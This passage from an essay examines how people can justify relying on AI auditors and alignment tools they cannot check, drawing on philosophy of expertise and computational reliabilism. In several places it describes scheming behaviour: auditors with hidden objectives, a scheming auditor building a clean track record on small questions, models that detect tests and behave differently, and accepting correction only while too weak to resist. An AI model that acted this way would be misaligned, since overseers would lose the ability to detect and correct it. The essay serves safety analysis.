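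A gate that tests each program under a time limit avoids these difficulties, but its scores can be misleading. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that shows how. With 100 tasks, the original program can solve them all, but too slowly to finish any within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to pass but unable to solve another at all. After 50 updates, the score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. The loss involves no deception, and occasional tests with a much longer time limit would reveal it.

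A proof requirement would have blocked all 50 updates, but it would also block some good ones elsewhere. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an AI that could do serious damage, although a company competing with less cautious rivals might not want to accept it.

### Certificates that a tool writes for itself

Gödel's theorem implies that only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so people should stop using any theory that does. The correctness proof for the Lean checker con-leche avoids this problem by assuming that set theory is consistent.

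People therefore have to get some of their confidence from outside the tool. Mathematicians accept Peano arithmetic because its axioms plainly describe counting. Somebody who accepts it for that reason already believes its theorems are true, so they also have good reason to accept T₁, and then T₂.

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure in their sense. This leaves room for human judgement but is no evidence that the judgement is good. A reviewer who follows a fixed checklist is almost as predictable as a program, and an AI that had seen enough of the reviewer's decisions could learn what gets approved.

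The results about proof also start from an exact statement of what a system should do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give their agents a goal written in symbols, and Melo and colleagues assume somebody has already written the judge. Nobody has such a statement for "acts as its users intend". If somebody found one, Löb's and Rice's theorems would not prevent people from proving that a suitably designed system satisfies it.

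## Relying on experts whose work one cannot check

People act every day on claims they could not prove or check, as when patients rely on doctors or physicists rely on other physicists. Philosophers have asked for decades what makes this reasonable, mostly with human experts in mind. The same question applies to an alignment tool whose work nobody can follow.

### Ninety-nine authors

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the best-known example, a physics article of three and a half pages with 99 authors. The article reported how often high-energy light produces "charmed" particles. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took physicists perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. According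 to William Bugg, one of the 99, no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

According to Hardwig, each author and every reader is in the position of a person, B, who has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are about A, so they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. But B's belief in the claim is still rational. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them would depend on more evidence they had never seen.

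If the physicists know what they published, then either a person can know something "vicariously", on evidence that they do not possess and may not even understand, or only the community knows it. A natural objection is that knowing requires having the evidence, so the physicists had only a well-founded belief. Hardwig accepts that a philosopher could say this, but it would mean that much of modern science is not knowledge.

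An overseer can leave this dispute open, because a well-founded belief is enough to act on. Hardwig requires every chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence, and this condition matters more. For the physics article, the 99 authors had the evidence between them. If an AI system judges a new model safe for reasons that no person or group of people could assess, the chain ends with the AI, and people need some way of telling whether it has the evidence.

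### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig made the layperson's reliance look blind. A novice who cannot assess an expert's reasons may still have evidence about the expert. Goldman lists five kinds that can help a novice choose between two experts who disagree:

1. the arguments each expert gives
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' opinions of them, including formal credentials
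4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Suppose two AI auditors disagree about whether a new model is scheming, and the person who has to decide cannot follow either analysis.

Someone who can't check two auditors' work can still watch them argue. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't tell whether any of the answers are true. Debate between AI systems relies partly on the same idea. Goldman also mentions how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, but he cites a legal scholar's warning that demeanour is a poor guide where experts are paid well for it. Training models on human approval in effect rewards demeanour too, so fluency should count for almost nothing in an AI auditor. And if both auditors are copies of one model, an argument may go unanswered only because the critic has the same gaps in its knowledge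 as the speaker.

Agreement is where copies do the most damage. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and uses probability theory to show that the followers add nothing. Let H be the claim that the model is safe. When a novice learns that expert X believes H, the odds of H change by the factor

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false).

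If a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds change again, by the factor

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

For a blind follower, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence that X is right only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong.

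Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and auditor X passes 80% of safe models and 20% of scheming ones. A pass from X raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 80%. If a second auditor always agrees with X, its agreement leaves the chance at 80%. If the second auditor instead agrees with 90% of X's correct passes and only 45% of its wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance to about 89%.

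Copies of one model are slightly better than the guru's followers, because a second run may avoid a slip that the first made by chance. But after enough runs to average out such slips, more copies add nothing. Goldman also rejects the suggestion that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is evidence that they aren't, because people in one field are so often influenced by the same third parties. The case for rejecting it is stronger for AI models, since Kohli found so much overlap in the errors of models from different developers.

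Copying weakens the evidence from credentials less than the evidence from agreement, because a test passed by one copy is evidence about every copy run under the same conditions. Goldman also thinks a novice can infer that a proven expert's students have probably acquired similar knowledge, though he adds that some experts are worse than others at passing on what they know. A company makes roughly the same inference when it relies on a new model because a well-tested one helped to train it. A credential is also only as reliable as whoever awards it. If another copy of the model awards it, it adds no independent evidence, like agreement among a guru's followers. If people award it, it covers only what they were able to examine.

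A human expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The commercial interests of a company that audits its own models are just as easy to see. But nobody choosing a tool can look up whether an AI auditor has a hidden objective, because that is what alignment tools are supposed to discover. Copies of one model would probably share any such objective, so a novice choosing among them would have no disinterested expert to prefer.

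Hardwig points out that suspicions of this kind matter more to laypeople than to experts, because experts can test a biased colleague's arguments and detect the bias. When AI systems work beyond human understanding, people no longer have human experts who can test the systems' arguments for them.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's answers without being experts themselves, because many questions are hard only for a time. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. An expert who repeatedly predicts correctly, on questions with a great many possible answers, is unlikely to be guessing.

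An AI auditor could earn a track record by predicting what new models will do next month, and that record would apply to every copy of the auditor. Predicting that a model will never try to seize power is less useful, because if the prediction is wrong, everyone may find out only when it is too late to choose another auditor. A scheming auditor could also build a perfect record on smaller questions first.

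When the auditors are copies of one model, their agreement and interests are of little use for choosing between them, and the remaining evidence is about the model as a whole. Using that evidence well still takes some expertise, because a novice has to know which certifiers are competent and whether the questions on an expert's record resemble the one at hand. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

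### Computations that no group of people can survey

The physicists could divide their experiment among 99 people, but in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) points out that no group of people, however large, can in practice reproduce or understand the calculations in most computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if they do not know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result, and essentially epistemically opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all this.

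Recording every step would not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but could not recognise turbulence or temperature in it. People who can read every number in a neural network are in much the same position.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) accepts that people cannot survey such processes but argues that they can still be justified in believing the results. Its theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. When a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next is likely to be good too, but an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck. Similarly, a researcher can be justified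 in believing a simulation's results because the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it reached them.

Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which researchers verify that the program solves the equations it is meant to solve and validate its results against measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result. The third is how well similar techniques have worked before, and the fourth is expert opinion. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger because they depend on mathematics.

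One example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other divided the population into areas, each linked to its nearest airport. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is a good reason to believe the date. The second simulation's estimate of the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher because it left out most of the detail about who meets whom. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not have exposed a mistake in those conditions. Researchers who compare several alignment tools likewise have to ask what the tools share.

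*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against treating accuracy as reliability. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported that it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán replies that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, so no pattern in a face can justify calling someone a criminal. A detector for scheming might similarly sort the test models almost perfectly by a feature that has nothing to do with scheming, and its score would not reveal this.

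For this reason Durán wants evidence that the system performs well technically, that it uses sound scientific concepts, and that scientific communities have examined its results. He leaves open how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict. He also discusses a problem raised by Humphreys, that some errors are so rare they barely affect a success rate but are very serious when they happen. For example, an auditor that judges 9,999 models correctly and then approves a catastrophic one would have a success rate of 99.99%.

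### How anyone knows that a process is reliable

An obvious objection to computational reliabilism is that somebody first has to establish that the process is reliable. Traditional reliabilists answer that if the process is in fact reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified, whether or not anyone knows that it is reliable. This stops the regress, but it does not help an overseer decide whether to use a tool, because a reliable tool and an unreliable one may look identical.

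Durán and Formanek therefore give a different answer. They describe a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that is supposed to start from a random arrangement. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however careful the rest of the work was. So they divide justification into two steps. A researcher may believe a result because a reliable method produced it, without first justifying the method. But to claim that the method is reliable, the researcher must give reasons, and the procedures behind those reasons must also be reliable. They admit in a footnote that they cannot say where this chain ends.

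This is the regress again, and how serious it is depends on the tool. With a weather forecast, the regress soon reaches something anyone can check, such as whether it rained. With a tool that detects scheming, it reaches tests on models that researchers trained to scheme, and then we have to assume that other scheming models resemble them.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, agree that people need reasons they can state, because nobody can step outside their own perspective to see whether a process is reliable. They add that the process includes the person who uses the machine. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while one who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable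 process for one person and an unreliable one for another, and testing an AI auditor without its users would miss that difference.

The required standard also rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays may know it well enough if a mistake would cost them a small fine, but they ought to check the hours if a mistake would be disastrous. Schmidt and Blatt apply this to computers. On their view, an auditor with a given error rate might justify releasing a translation program but not a system that could do enormous harm.

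Most users cannot judge these systems themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that they rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to public criticism. A certifier would need a description of the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. This is a sensible division of labour as long as some specialists can understand the description. If an AI designed the auditor and no specialist can say why the design works, the certifier cannot judge it either.

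### Reliance and trust

Philosophers often use "trust" to mean something more than well-founded reliance. In an influential 1986 article, Annette Baier illustrated the difference with the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill. Richard Holton later connected the extra element in trust with a readiness to feel betrayed, and Katherine Hawley connected it with the belief that someone has made a commitment and will keep it.

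By any of these standards, people rely on Lean's kernel without trusting it, and anyone who feels betrayed by a bug in it must feel betrayed by the people who wrote it. An AI agent is harder to classify because it can write that it will do its best, and its users may well feel betrayed if it is scheming. It is an open question whether any current model has goodwill or can make a commitment. Leike's automated researcher might not need either, as long as it had the right aims.

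According to Peters's *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), the philosopher of science Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that every satisfactory account of how scientists depend on one another requires trust between them, and that one cannot appropriately trust an opaque AI application. Scientists can challenge a colleague's judgement, ask to see the procedure and hold the colleague responsible for misconduct, but an AI application cannot be responsible in this sense. Peters disagrees and argues that people can have epistemic trust in AI-based science without full transparency.

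Koskinen seems right that trust in Hardwig's example rested partly on accountability. None of the 99 authors could check the whole experiment, so each depended on the others to be careful and honest. Hardwig mentions that scientists are horrified when someone exposes a fraud, because it forces each of them to see how much of their own work rests on results they have not verified. If AI agents do the research and nobody can hold them responsible, people need a substitute for accountability. Testing and monitoring can replace some of it. So can holding the developers responsible, though developers who do not understand the tool either can answer only for how carefully they tested it.

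### Delegating without verifying first

An argument from 2026 is meant to keep a role for trust without requiring that an AI be morally responsible. It concerns an AI judge that evaluates other models and does alignment research. The judge has to decide what counts as misalignment in a particular situation and test whether a model's behaviour meets that definition. Only the second task has a standard to work from. To verify beforehand that the judge will do the first task correctly, people would already need to know what an aligned model looks like in every situation. On this argument, they should ask under what conditions they can safely delegate to the judge instead of whether they can verify its alignment.

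The model for this is an official who meets a case that the rules do not settle and has to use discretion. The argument proposes three conditions for giving an AI judge similar discretion:

- The judge is built in a way that allows it to handle cases its principles leave open.
- It handles them predictably and consistently.
- People can find and correct its mistakes, and it accepts correction.

This approach is better than demanding perfect alignment first. People routinely delegate to imperfect officials, and a judge whose mistakes they can reverse may be safer than a better judge whose rare mistakes are permanent. The approach also fits Leike's plan for an automated researcher.

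But somebody has to find out whether the judge meets each condition. A judge might be consistent only in the cases people have tried, and might accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. The argument includes the concession that a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them hides the mistakes people are supposed to correct. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model so often wrote in preliminary tests that it was being tested. Nobody has yet proposed a way to measure whether a judge has the right kind of discretion.

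The third condition also conflicts with the reason for giving up verification. If the first task has no independent standard, people may be unable to recognise a mistake in it, and so unable to correct it. An official who always resolves doubtful cases in the applicant's favour is predictable but may often be wrong. Citizens can appeal to a court that understands the law at least as well as the official, but an AI judge beyond human understanding would have no such court above it.

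So the argument still requires verification, but of three narrower things instead of alignment, which is very broad. That could help a lot, since people may be able to test whether a system accepts correction on small matters long before they can define alignment.

### When a tool goes beyond every past test

Suppose an AI auditor has an excellent record on models up to some level of capability, and a company now wants it to assess a more capable one. The accounts differ in what they would have required before anyone relied on the auditor and in what they imply for the new case.

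| Account | What would justify relying on the auditor | What follows for the more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwig: deference to experts | Good reasons to think that the auditor has the evidence | Deference is still rational if those reasons still hold, but no human expert can confirm that they do |
| Goldman: evidence about the expert | Mainly a track record that novices can verify | The record counts only as far as the new question resembles the old ones |
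| Durán and Formanek: computational reliabilism | A reliable process, and reasons for thinking it reliable | Someone must give a reason to think the process is still reliable outside the tested range |
| Schmidt and Blatt: reliability relative to users and stakes | The same for the auditor and its users together, with a higher standard for higher stakes | The standard is highest where the evidence is thinnest |
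| Baier and later writers: trust | Goodwill or a commitment on the auditor's part | Goodwill would be a reason to expect honesty in new situations, but people have to infer it from old ones |
| Conditional delegation | Sound discretion, consistency and openness to correction | People may delegate only if they could still discover and reverse a wrong verdict |

Trust looks attractive here because it extends to situations that nobody foresaw. People trust a friend in a new kind of emergency because they think the friend cares about them. They have a fair idea of how a caring person behaves under pressure, because they are people themselves and have known others all their lives. They have no comparable experience with AI models, whose good behaviour so far might come from goodwill, from habits that fail in new situations, or from scheming.

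Durán defines a reliable system as one that would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that never occur. People need this reliability from the auditor, but a record alone cannot establish it. His example of the microscope suggests that a theory of why the auditor works could. People believe what a good microscope shows them of a specimen nobody has examined before, partly because its makers applied known laws of optics that hold for the new specimen too. A similar theory for the auditor would let people judge whether it should work on a more capable model. If only an AI could understand the theory, they would need a reason to rely on that AI.

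For some tasks, people need neither a theory nor a track record. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who must approve an AI's schedule for a conference. If the organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict has a known minimum chance of failing, however the AI produced it. As in the rewinding protocol, a modest number of random checks will very probably expose a schedule with many conflicts, even if the AI is far more capable than any tested before. Methods that calibrate a checker on labelled examples have no such guarantee, because they depend on how well the examples represent later use.

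The organiser can do this because the requirements are all written down and the AI cannot alter the records. The company that wants a verdict on its new model has no complete list of what a safe model must do, and it cannot randomly sample situations that will arise only after the model is in use.
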